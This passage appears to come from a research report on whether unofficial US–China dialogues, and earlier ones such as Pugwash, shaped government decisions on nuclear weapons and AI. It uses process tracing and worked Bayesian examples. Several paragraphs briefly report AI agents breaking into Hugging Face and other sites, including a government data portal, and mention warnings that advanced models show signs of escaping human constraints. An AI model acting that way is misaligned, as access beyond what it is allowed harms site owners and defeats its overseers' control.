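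Çuhadar found one occasion on which unofficial talks affected the outcome. The organisers had carried out their transfer strategies well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. One success can't show whether all three conditions were necessary, but it suggests that organisers control only part of what matters, because negotiators and their leaders decide whether to listen.

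According to Çuhadar and Dayton, the most direct routes were to contact the official negotiators and mediators or to have participants join the official talks, often as advisers. An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations. The summit failed, so a study that counted only signed agreements would have missed this transfer.

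Unequal transfer was a barrier in the 2009 comparison. If people from only one side of a dialogue join their government's delegation, the other delegation may hear the dialogue's ideas for the first time in negotiations and mistake them for its opponent's demands. US–China dialogues on AI run this risk because the Chinese participants have closer ties to their government, so Chinese officials could already be familiar with a proposal that is new to American officials.

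*Tracking for peace* (De Vries and Maoz, 2013) explored the experiences of Israeli Jews who had joined unofficial talks with Palestinians, and identified obstacles that keep such talks from significantly affecting politics. The study is useful for learning what participants think limits the talks' influence, but it covers only the Israeli side. People who have spent a lot of time on a dialogue may also prefer to blame a disappointing result on obstacles outside the talks.

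### Talks with no negotiation to influence

Even a well-planned dialogue has trouble influencing official talks when none are taking place. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, studied unofficial efforts during the wars in Yemen and Syria, drawing on 31 interviews and on workshops with 25 people. The people they spoke to had taken part in, organised or funded official or unofficial efforts. Paffenholz and Hashem concluded that people in both countries were trying to pass ideas to the official negotiations but had largely failed.

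The main reason was that official negotiations had stalled. One participant in the Syrian efforts said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product." Interviewees also complained of superficial meetings, irregular funding and organisers who did not agree on a joint message. Participants, especially women, faced hostility and attacks on social media. None of the detailed examples of successful transfer came from projects that women led or took part in.

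Paffenholz and Hashem had trouble establishing what had succeeded. Interviewees gave few details of their successes and often sounded cynical about them, and some doubted that anyone could measure transfer. To make claims of transfer easier to check, they suggest asking what is being transferred, to whom, and how. An organiser's claim that a dialogue "influenced thinking in Washington", for example, is too vague on all three points.

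When official talks stop, organisers can turn to the public. The Geneva Initiative, a project of Israeli and Palestinian elites led by the former Israeli deputy foreign minister Yossi Beilin, first focused on people close to the negotiators. After the negotiations collapsed, it campaigned for public support for its plan. Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020), in *Transfer 2.0*, argue that researchers can also use the idea of transfer to assess other ways of including people in peace talks, such as national dialogue conferences and consultation bodies.

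In the two years without official talks on AI, the unofficial dialogues were a little like those on Syria. Participants could brief each government separately, but there was no joint negotiation to which they could contribute ideas. If few of their ideas reached policy in that time, that would be weak evidence about the quality of the meetings.

### Why organisers overrate their own meetings

Rouhana first criticises the design of the workshops. He divides the claim that they help to end conflicts into two links. The activities in the room must change the participants in some definite way, and that change must then affect the conflict outside. Researchers can test the first link with ordinary methods. The second is much harder to test, but he thinks organisers should at least spell it out. Most of them define their goal only as contributing to resolving the conflict, without explaining what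 would change or how, so no result could show that they had failed to meet it.

He also explains why honest organisers overestimate their effect. Their reputations and funding depend on the work, and a facilitator from abroad sees the conflict mainly through the workshop. If the participants come to trust each other, the facilitator may report that trust between the two peoples has improved. The participants, however, spend the next month living in the conflict, where the workshop is one event among many. They are also a tiny share of the thousands of people who might have influenced opinion just as much.

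In the best test that Rouhana describes, Bargal and Bar compared the attitudes of Arab and Jewish high-school students who had attended workshops with those of students who had not, in each year from 1984 to 1988. Attitudes moved in the hoped-for direction in some years and in the opposite direction in others. Bargal and Bar concluded that political events might explain the changes better than the workshops did. They also thought their questionnaires had missed some of what happened to the students. That may be true, but organisers with disappointing results have a motive to think so.

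A researcher who studied only one of the good years would have reported success, and a survey of a single AI dialogue could mislead in the same way.

Rouhana sees practical and ethical objections to experiments on real dialogues. Eminent people resent being experimental subjects, questionnaires intrude on the conversation, and records may breach confidentiality. He proposes experiments with students instead. In one, each group would spend two 90-minute sessions on a different activity, such as explaining each side's political needs, sensitivity training, or practice in negotiation. Researchers would then compare how the groups think about the conflict and whether they can reach an agreement.

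Researchers could use the same design to study dialogues on AI. They could randomly assign students either to draft a joint text on AI incidents or only to learn how the other side sees such incidents, then compare what the two groups believe and support a month later. The results would only be a guide, because students might respond differently from former arms-control officials.

Some effects would not show up in any experiment. An idea that both sides have helped to shape may go unused for ten years, then become useful when the balance of power or the leadership changes. Rouhana quotes the political scientist Alexander George, who called this a capital investment in political ideas, and adds that the return could be nil. The argument is reasonable, but it also lets organisers claim that any failed dialogue will prove useful later. It would be more convincing if organisers recorded their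 ideas, with dates, before governments adopted them.

### Pugwash

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have the longest record of private talks about a catastrophic technology. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London, signed by Albert Einstein and ten other scientists and thinkers, that warned of the hydrogen bomb and called on scientists to meet. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*).

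Pugwash combined private discussion with public statements. Scientists exchanged views at invitation-only conferences, and from 1961 smaller working groups studied particular problems. They hoped to pass their findings to governments quietly, through political contacts. The leadership also wrote public texts, including the six-page Vienna Declaration of 1958, which went through several drafts and covered the arms race, the dangers of bomb tests and the responsibilities of scientists.

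Drafting the public text does not seem to have seriously harmed the discussions, perhaps because the text dealt with broad principles while the working groups kept their detailed ideas for private channels. Delegates therefore didn't have to defend every technical proposal in public. But the conversations were never as free as the founders hoped. Joseph Rotblat, the first secretary general, said participants represented "nobody but ourselves", but Kraft and Sachse found constant posturing on behalf of nations and blocs at the meetings.

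### What historians credit to Pugwash, and what they dispute

Historians have linked Pugwash to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water; the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons; and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Kai-Henrik Barth credits the conferences with new ideas that shaped policy, especially on the first two treaties. Bernd Kubbig, who studied the missile-defence treaty, called the scientists "icebreakers". Senior politicians, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt, also acknowledged that the work was useful.

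The foundation Open Philanthropy paid the Urban Institute to review this literature, and Karnofsky (2019) introduced the review in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. The review found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash had played a very important role in enabling the treaties of 1963 and 1972. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, describe Pugwash's impact on world politics as "modest". Both could be right, since Pugwash could have mattered a great deal to the two treaties and much less to the decades of politics around them.

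Participants, above all Rotblat, wrote many of the early histories of Pugwash and highlighted its successes. Kraft and Sachse still call its influence on governments a "thorny question" and say that much about the organisation's inner workings is unknown. Tension between the Cold War blocs was also easing in those years, which could explain both the growth of Pugwash and the treaties.

The account of missile defence is stronger because it includes a change in participants' beliefs. Soviet scientists at first saw missile defence as harmless or good, while their American colleagues thought it dangerous. The Americans reasoned that each side refrains from attacking because the other could still strike back with devastating force. If one side built a defence that could stop a weakened retaliation, the other could no longer rely on its deterrent and would build more missiles to overcome the defence.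 Limiting defences would therefore make both sides safer. As Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the Americans worked hard to persuade the Soviet participants of this, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit such defences.

The sequence fits the theory of the epistemic community better than Kelman's. The Soviet scientists needed to follow an argument and have access to people in Moscow, but they did not need to like the Americans or feel understood by them. The sequence doesn't prove that the scientists caused the treaty, because Soviet leaders may also have wanted to save money or to stop an American system that worked better than theirs.

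The political scientist Matthew Evangelista read files in Moscow from the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, and learned something about how Pugwash had affected Soviet policy. Researchers on AI dialogues lack this sort of evidence, but it isn't neutral. One document he found particularly valuable was a 1972 report on 15 years of Pugwash by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group. Soviet organisers, like American ones, had to satisfy their funders, and Millionshchikov wrote the report to justify continued government support.

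### The price of taking part

Governments and critics on both sides of the Cold War made it risky to take part in the Pugwash conferences. A US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of the conferences in 1961, and the harshest American critics called Pugwash a communist front. Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism. Its leaders tried to protect it by recruiting Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including some with ties to government. The British physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped found Pugwash, stepped back because he feared his left-wing views would damage its reputation.

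Burhop's decision shows how suspicion at home can change who attends, even when nobody has yet lost influence. His absence probably made Pugwash more credible in London and Washington, but it also meant losing someone whose views would have been useful in a discussion between East and West.

Participants with close ties to government were best placed to carry ideas into policy, but the government could also order them to stay away. Some American participants kept in touch with the White House, partly because their foreign counterparts took them more seriously if they did. In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade members of the advisory board of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an American government body, to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash.

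China and Czechoslovakia controlled their scientists much more tightly. Lodovica Clavarino, one of the reviewers in the 2019 forum, points out that influence can also run the other way, from a regime to the network of scientists. A Chinese delegate might attend to present Beijing's position to foreigners. If his foreign colleagues go home with a better opinion of that position, the dialogue has changed their minds, but the influence came from the Chinese government.

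The agreement between American and Soviet scientists also left out other participants. In the 1960s both groups took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while Japanese participants, like much of the Japanese public, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. An AI dialogue limited to the two leading countries could similarly reach agreement sooner by leaving out people who object to its premise.

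### The American and Chinese nuclear dialogue

From the mid-2000s until 2019, American and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons met in a series of Track 1.5 talks. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran the series with Chinese partners and US government support. Officials and military officers attended in a private capacity. The aim was to exchange perceptions, and the Americans hoped that official talks would follow.

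Each side came to know the other's position well. Chinese participants explained their country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and their fear that American missile defences could cancel out a small arsenal. They pressed the Americans to accept publicly that neither country could escape the other's retaliation. The Americans asked for China to be more open about how many weapons it had and planned to build.

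Regular official talks did not follow, because better understanding did not change either government's position. Beijing held that the United States and Russia should first cut their much larger arsenals, and that secrecy protects the weaker side. Washington would not declare that it accepted mutual vulnerability. The governments held a round of arms control consultations in November 2023, but China suspended the consultations in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

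Insiders produced the main reviews of the series, which date from 2020. David Santoro, who wrote one with Robert Gromoll, worked on nuclear policy at the Pacific Forum, and Brad Roberts, who led another, had been a senior Pentagon official. Their access makes them well informed, but Rouhana's warning about organisers applies to them too.

The participants in this US–Chinese series weren't trying to produce joint recommendations, so drafting did not get in the way of exchanging perceptions. The hope for official talks could have, however. If an American sponsor judges the series by whether the Chinese government agrees to negotiate, 15 years of useful explanations will look like failure. The Chinese side may be comfortable with unofficial meetings because they satisfy the demand for dialogue without committing Beijing to anything.

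By 1972 the Soviet Union had an arsenal comparable to the American one and both governments wanted an agreement, so the scientists persuaded at Pugwash had a negotiation to influence. China, by contrast, was the weaker country and saw limits and openness as a trap. Its experts could understand the American argument and still reject it.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

China avoided official nuclear talks while it was behind, but it may not do the same with AI. Shanahan, the retired general, found his Chinese counterparts more willing to talk even while they felt behind, and the two governments agreed in 2026 to restart official talks. Being behind may matter less when the danger is an accident or a terrorist attack, because discussing those risks reveals less than sharing a count of warheads. China's old objection could easily return in talks about limiting the most advanced systems.

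A bigger difference is that companies build AI systems. A Soviet physicist who persuaded his government in 1970 had persuaded the owner of every Soviet missile. If an American adviser persuades an official that AI systems need a certain test, the official must still turn the idea into a rule and find a way to check that companies obey it. But a company can adopt a safety practice within a month, without waiting for a treaty, so one well-placed participant may achieve something that no Pugwash scientist could.

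AI company researchers are also less free than Pugwash scientists claimed to be. Physicists could present their knowledge as part of a common scientific language, and the general principles of a bomb were widely known by the 1950s. Researchers at AI companies have to consider both their government and their employer's commercial secrets, some of which are needed to discuss the risks.

Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the missile-defence treaty, long enough for the same scientists to return to an argument repeatedly. AI changes so fast that a proposal to restrict a particular kind of model could be out of date before it reached a minister. Ideas about procedure, such as who must answer an emergency call and how quickly, should stay useful for longer.

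Historians of AI dialogues may never get the kind of evidence that Evangelista found in Moscow. Governments usually release at least some of their files after a few decades, but companies have no general duty to do so, and participants under the Chatham House Rule may leave few notes. Organisers could partly make up for this by asking each delegate to write down, before and after a meeting, what they believe and which policies they support. An archive could seal the notes for 20 years, which would spare delegates the embarrassment of a published survey. A historian in the 2040s could then compare a professor's notes with what the professor later told the Chinese government.

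## Tracing government decisions back to US–China talks on AI

Historians of Pugwash could eventually read Soviet files, but a researcher who wants to know whether a private dialogue on AI influenced Washington or Beijing has only published texts, dates and insiders' accounts. The usual method is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking whether each step it implies left evidence. If an idea went from a private meeting to a presidential summit, somebody must have briefed an official, the official must have passed the idea on, and some of it should appear in the final text. The researcher also has to ask whether the same evidence would exist if the dialogue had made no difference.

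### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running series is the best one to test. It grew out of a July 2019 conference hosted by Tsinghua University. After a session there on AI governance, Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister about a dialogue between the two countries, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, gave this account at a January 2025 webinar, which Brookings published as *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). By then the teams had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online.

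Colin Kahl, who had run Pentagon policy under President Biden, led the American delegation. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series at Brookings, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, also took part. The Chinese team draws on more than 20 experts, who meet on their own between rounds. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, pays for the work.

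The participants published nothing for the first few years. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail and sent them to the other before the meeting. Meserole worried that if American planners thought Chinese engineers didn't understand these failures, they might expect China to rush unsafe weapons into service and then neglect American safeguards to keep up. A competent Chinese memo would give them less reason to expect this. Meserole believes the memos worked, though he named no planner they had persuaded.

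Schneider's games had a similar purpose. She wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without saying which country was responsible. In later in-person games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that their choices showed which dangers each feared most.

The main product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the working group on terminology in 2023, said that when the group discussed a phrase such as "meaningful human control", it also wanted to learn why the two sides understood it differently. Drafting a text and exchanging perceptions at the same time probably conflicted less than usual because a definition doesn't require a government to do anything, so delegates had little to defend at home. Xiao was encouraged that the five permanent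 members of the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

The organisers are fairly modest about the series. Xiao thinks it achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but says political tension limited its progress and new sanctions make it harder to meet. Hass calls the progress jagged. His colleague Edelman said in the Brookings podcast of July 2026 that such talks explore ideas rather than policies, and that governments have "total deniability in the outcomes" and can take up some of the ideas or none. As a former official, he sees this as useful because people in government have no time to hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies.

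Deniability makes influence harder to trace. A government that adopts an idea from a dialogue need not admit it, so official silence is weak evidence that the dialogue failed. Organisers can also claim too much credit with little risk that an official will publicly disagree.

### The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan, the retired air force general, told KPBS that the agreement was possible only because of years of quiet Track II dialogue on this subject. His is the strongest claim of influence that any participant in the AI dialogues has made about a specific government decision.

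If Shanahan is right, the evidence should show that delegates briefed officials before the agreement, that its wording matches something the participants had already written or proposed, and that they reached the idea before the two governments did. Officials who worked on the agreement should also be able to confirm that the dialogue helped.

There is good evidence of briefings on the American side. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a May 2024 round of talks that Shanahan attended. Beforehand, the American team met Pentagon officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. Another participant, a former senior official, said that people like him also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

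But it is hard to connect those briefings to the sentence on nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop doesn't name the organiser of the talks in Thailand, so they may not have been part of the Brookings–Tsinghua series. The Americans went mainly to finish proposed standards for testing military AI, although Shanahan mentioned nuclear command and control as one reason for holding such talks. Nobody has described a briefing in Beijing.

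The wording of the pledge is weaker evidence. Kahl said at the 2025 webinar that keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the points the two teams had found they agreed on, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. His phrase is close to the official one, but he used it two months after the summit. A dated memo from 2022 or 2023 with a similar sentence would be much more convincing. Forrest, the funder, went further and credited the glossary with the progress on nuclear weapons. But the glossary came out only three months before the summit, and a list of definitions is very different from a pledge.

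Schneider recalled that the dialogue's first attempt to use scenarios already included AI and nuclear weapons, so the participants probably discussed the subject well before the presidents did. This timing is consistent with the dialogue having had influence, but it is weak evidence, because any series that started in 2019 and touched on nuclear weapons would also fit, however little influence it had.

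All three former officials who give Track II some credit had left government by the time of the agreement. Shanahan retired around 2020, the unnamed participant had retired before joining the talks, and Kahl had moved on to lead the American delegation. They know what happened in the dialogue, but none has described what persuaded the officials who prepared the summit.

### Other explanations for the agreement

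The Biden administration had already promised, in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl was head of Pentagon policy at the time. So the principle may have entered the dialogue from the American government, partly through Kahl himself.

Washington also asked Beijing directly. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would make decisions on nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had done. Since the United States had already made this commitment, Track II can't have been necessary for the American half of the agreement. If it was necessary at all, it was for the Chinese half, so the question is why Beijing agreed that November.

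The 2023 summit in California is another possible cause of the nuclear agreement, since Biden and Xi agreed there to hold official talks on AI. The unnamed former official told DefenseScoop, "with some degree of confidence", that AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results without the unofficial Track II dialogues, because officials have to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to a president. If he is right, Track II helped the nuclear agreement indirectly, by helping to put AI on the presidents' agenda. However, ChatGPT had come out a year before the summit, and by late 2023 most governments were discussing AI without any help from Track II.

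The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 were the closest in time to the agreement, which came six months later. By Hass's account they were "shambolic", which makes it harder to believe that they produced a pledge on nuclear weapons and helps Shanahan's case a little. But the staff of two presidents have many other chances to talk before a summit, and they already had the American request.

Beijing also gave up little by making the pledge, which was one sentence about one kind of decision and came without inspections. China would have needed much more persuading to accept limits on its missiles. It is plausible that five years of dialogue helped Chinese experts think the idea through, so that they could advise their government when the Americans asked. That would be a real contribution, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the agreement was possible only because of Track II.

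### Why an official's testimony weighs more

Sarah Beran's account is better evidence of influence, though for a different decision. She describes how American officials floated ideas for renewed military talks in Track II, then negotiated them officially. China had cut off the talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. At their 2023 summit, Biden and Xi agreed to restore them.

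A delegate who suggests an idea to an official and later sees a similar policy doesn't know what happened in between. The official may have heard the idea from three other people that week, or may have already had it. Beran was an insider, so she knows where the ideas came from and what happened to them. Officials also have less reason than delegates do to credit outsiders, since they would usually rather take the credit themselves.

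Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a dialogue contributed to a decision. A delegate would say that it did 90 per cent of the time if this were true, and 60 per cent of the time if it were false, because delegates tend to believe in their own meetings. An official would say so 50 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. After hearing each of them credit the dialogue, the researcher should believe it with these probabilities:

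Delegate: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

Official: (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83

The delegate's word barely moves the estimate, and another ten delegates with the same loyalties would add less than their number suggests. Beran, though, isn't an ordinary official. When she spoke to KPBS in September 2026, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues. If that raises the chance that she would credit Track II wrongly from 10 to 25 per cent, the researcher's estimate falls to 0.67:

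(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.67

Her account is still better evidence than a delegate's, and it includes details that someone could check, such as the level of the talks and the order of events.

It is also a smaller claim than Shanahan's. The Americans already had the ideas and used Track II to find out how Beijing would react before committing. The Chinese participants only had to pass on what they had heard, so no participant needed to change a belief or a policy preference. Both governments also had strong reasons of their own to restore military contact and might have done so without Track II.

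The channels have lasted into a second administration, a more durable result than most organisers can point to. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November 2026 in Washington, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### The official talks of 2026

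After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Participants in unofficial talks discussed the agreement within about a week, when Xiao recorded a podcast with Lu Chuanying, a regular member of the Chinese team, and two others. The programme notes for the podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), include the question "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?"

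Official talks began in September, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent gave no details of how it would work (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

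Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Three staff members of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Over the next day, the two governments published lists of results that went a little further. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House list was almost identical but used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, instead of "AI".

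The channel has no enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, and neither side has to slow its development of AI. It is a voluntary measure that makes accidents less likely to escalate. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China while his country was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

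The choice of negotiators is evidence against a large role for the private dialogues. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants are security scholars and former defence and White House officials, and the Track II teams that DefenseScoop described briefed the Pentagon. But a treasury secretary and a vice-premier for the economy led the 2026 government talks on AI, which were part of tariff negotiations. To influence those talks, people from the private dialogues would have had to reach quite different offices, in an administration that some participants say engages less with Track II than its predecessors did.

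Some influence clearly ran the other way, from government to the private organisers. Shortly before the September summit, Beran said that the National Committee was working out how to use whatever the two presidents said about AI as a starting point for its next Track II meeting. In November Bessent described the new official dialogue in a speech to the Committee. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

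The renewed talks could have several other causes. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model unusually skilled at cyberattacks, raised concern in both governments a month before the Beijing summit. Chow also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, who thinks the United States should talk because it can learn where Chinese AI is heading and where it is vulnerable. An official could agree with her without caring about catastrophic risk.

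Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was getting ahead, especially after 28 countries formed AI partnerships with Beijing in July (Asia Times, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings instead told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve discussions (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). These explanations of Trump's motives conflict, but neither requires a private dialogue to have changed anyone's mind.

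### Two proposals for an incident channel

The incident channel is the best candidate for influence by private dialogues in 2026. On 3 September, 17 days before Bessent's announcement, Xiao published an essay on the official talks, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She proposed that the relevant agencies in each country name emergency contact points for AI. These could later grow into a fuller system of crisis communication, covering major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models and large failures in critical infrastructure.

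An organiser of a Track II dialogue publicly suggested a policy very similar to one that an American cabinet member announced less than three weeks later. Although the similarity and timing suggest that the idea passed from the dialogue to the government, there are at least three reasons to doubt that it did.

American officials had probably been preparing for the September meeting for some time. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported on 21 July, citing Reuters, that the two governments were planning talks on the risks of their most powerful models. A government can adopt a new idea in 17 days, but more often it would already have chosen its main proposal.

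The idea was also obvious. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and reporters immediately compared the new channel to it. Two people who had never met could easily have proposed the same thing after reading about that summer's AI incidents.

Both proposals also came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Xiao mentioned the break-in in her essay and noted that an open-source Chinese model reportedly helped contain the agents. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had broken into other sites, including an Australian government data portal. If an agent from one country broke into a power company's systems in the other, officials would want to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. The Hugging Face break-in could have prompted both Xiao's essay and Bessent's proposal without either affecting the other.

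It is also possible that Xiao knew what officials were discussing and wrote in support of it. But in the same essay she complained that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, which left the United States to shape much of it. She seems unlikely to have written that on officials' instructions. Her complaint also suggests that nearly seven years of unofficial work had not given the Chinese government a public programme for the talks.

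A published agreement on the channel would allow a stricter test. "Tell each other about serious incidents" is too general to trace to one source, but more detailed provisions could be traceable. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that the system should have designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. If the governments adopted an unusual classification that matched an earlier Track II paper word for word, coincidence would be unlikely. If the final text is only three sentences long, the question will probably remain open until one of the negotiators publishes an account of the talks.

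The experts' later hopes also followed the official agenda. At a Brookings event in October, Chan hoped that the November talks would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. The governments had announced both in principle the month before. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Chan also said approval from the top in China "matters" because it signals that people may start to engage. If he is right, official talks may have done more to let Chinese experts speak in private than private talks did to bring about official ones.

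The next official round was due on 27 November, with preparations again running through the trade consultations (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

### Stronger words about human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, because superintelligence "may be too super". He didn't explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Eight weeks earlier, Trump had ruled out slowing AI development.

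Private dialogues are unlikely to explain such a quick change. Growing technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in the midterm elections had shown their opposition to unlimited data centres. Trump had also just talked to Xi in person. If a dialogue affects governments through years of contact between experts, the resulting shifts should be slower and their timing less closely tied to the news.

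The phrase "human control" appears in all the official statements since 2024, but they differ in what they require humans to control, so the phrase may not trace back to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Participants in those talks did discuss the term for the glossary, and Lu said that almost everyone in the war games stressed the need to keep a human in the loop.

| Date | Who | What humans must control |
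|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| July 2026 | Xi, at a conference in Shanghai | AI in general |
| September 2026 | China's account of the Washington summit | AI in general |
| 19 November 2026 | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | AI in general |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, on the Shenzhen meeting | Any major military operation |

Bessent described a much wider agreement than the nuclear one. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But in the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should guard against safety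 risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account contains no explicit military promise. Until Beijing confirms one, it is unsafe to treat Bessent's statement as a Chinese policy position or to trace it back to a dialogue.

Xi had also used nearly the same words about AI in general in his Shanghai speech in July, before the official talks began. The phrase is too common to trace to a particular conversation.

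Chinese official language about the danger has also become stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

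At the 2025 webinar, Hass had the impression that his Chinese colleagues doubted whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across the board, would come soon or at all. Lu said that current methods would not lead to it. Xiao said that scientists in China were fiercely debating the question. Less than two years later, a party journal was discussing a danger well beyond what Lu had expected.

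The dialogues may have contributed. Americans had raised these subjects with Chinese experts for years, and some of those experts advise officials. A researcher could find out who drafted the essay and whether they had attended a dialogue, then look for the same arguments in papers they had read there. If the change came mainly from the dialogues, milder versions of the warning should have appeared in official Chinese writing before the summer of 2026, while the talks were going on.

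The order of events suggests the incidents mattered more than the talks. Qiushi published its essay four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which gave Chinese officials a public example of agents escaping control. According to Xiao, the heads of two leading Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had also begun to talk openly about artificial general intelligence and safety testing. The party also has political reasons to warn about AI, since warnings about American models support China's claim to lead on global rules for the technology.

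Even if the incidents caused the change, private dialogues could have affected how quickly officials understood them. Lu had already worked through scenarios involving accidents with AI weapons with Americans. A ministry that wanted advice in July could have called someone who had spent years thinking about whether a machine's mistake would look like an attack. Outsiders would find almost no trace of such a call, and the adviser could have helped without having changed any opinions.

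## Company staff in private talks and their companies' later positions

AI companies can change their own practices quickly, so private dialogues might have their fastest effects through company staff, but few dialogues have included many of them. The best-known exception is a pair of meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023, where employees of the North American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts.

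### The Geneva meetings

The Financial Times disclosed the talks in January 2024, and other outlets' accounts differed in some details. According to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024), the companies sent scientists and policy experts to meet people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing but sent nobody.

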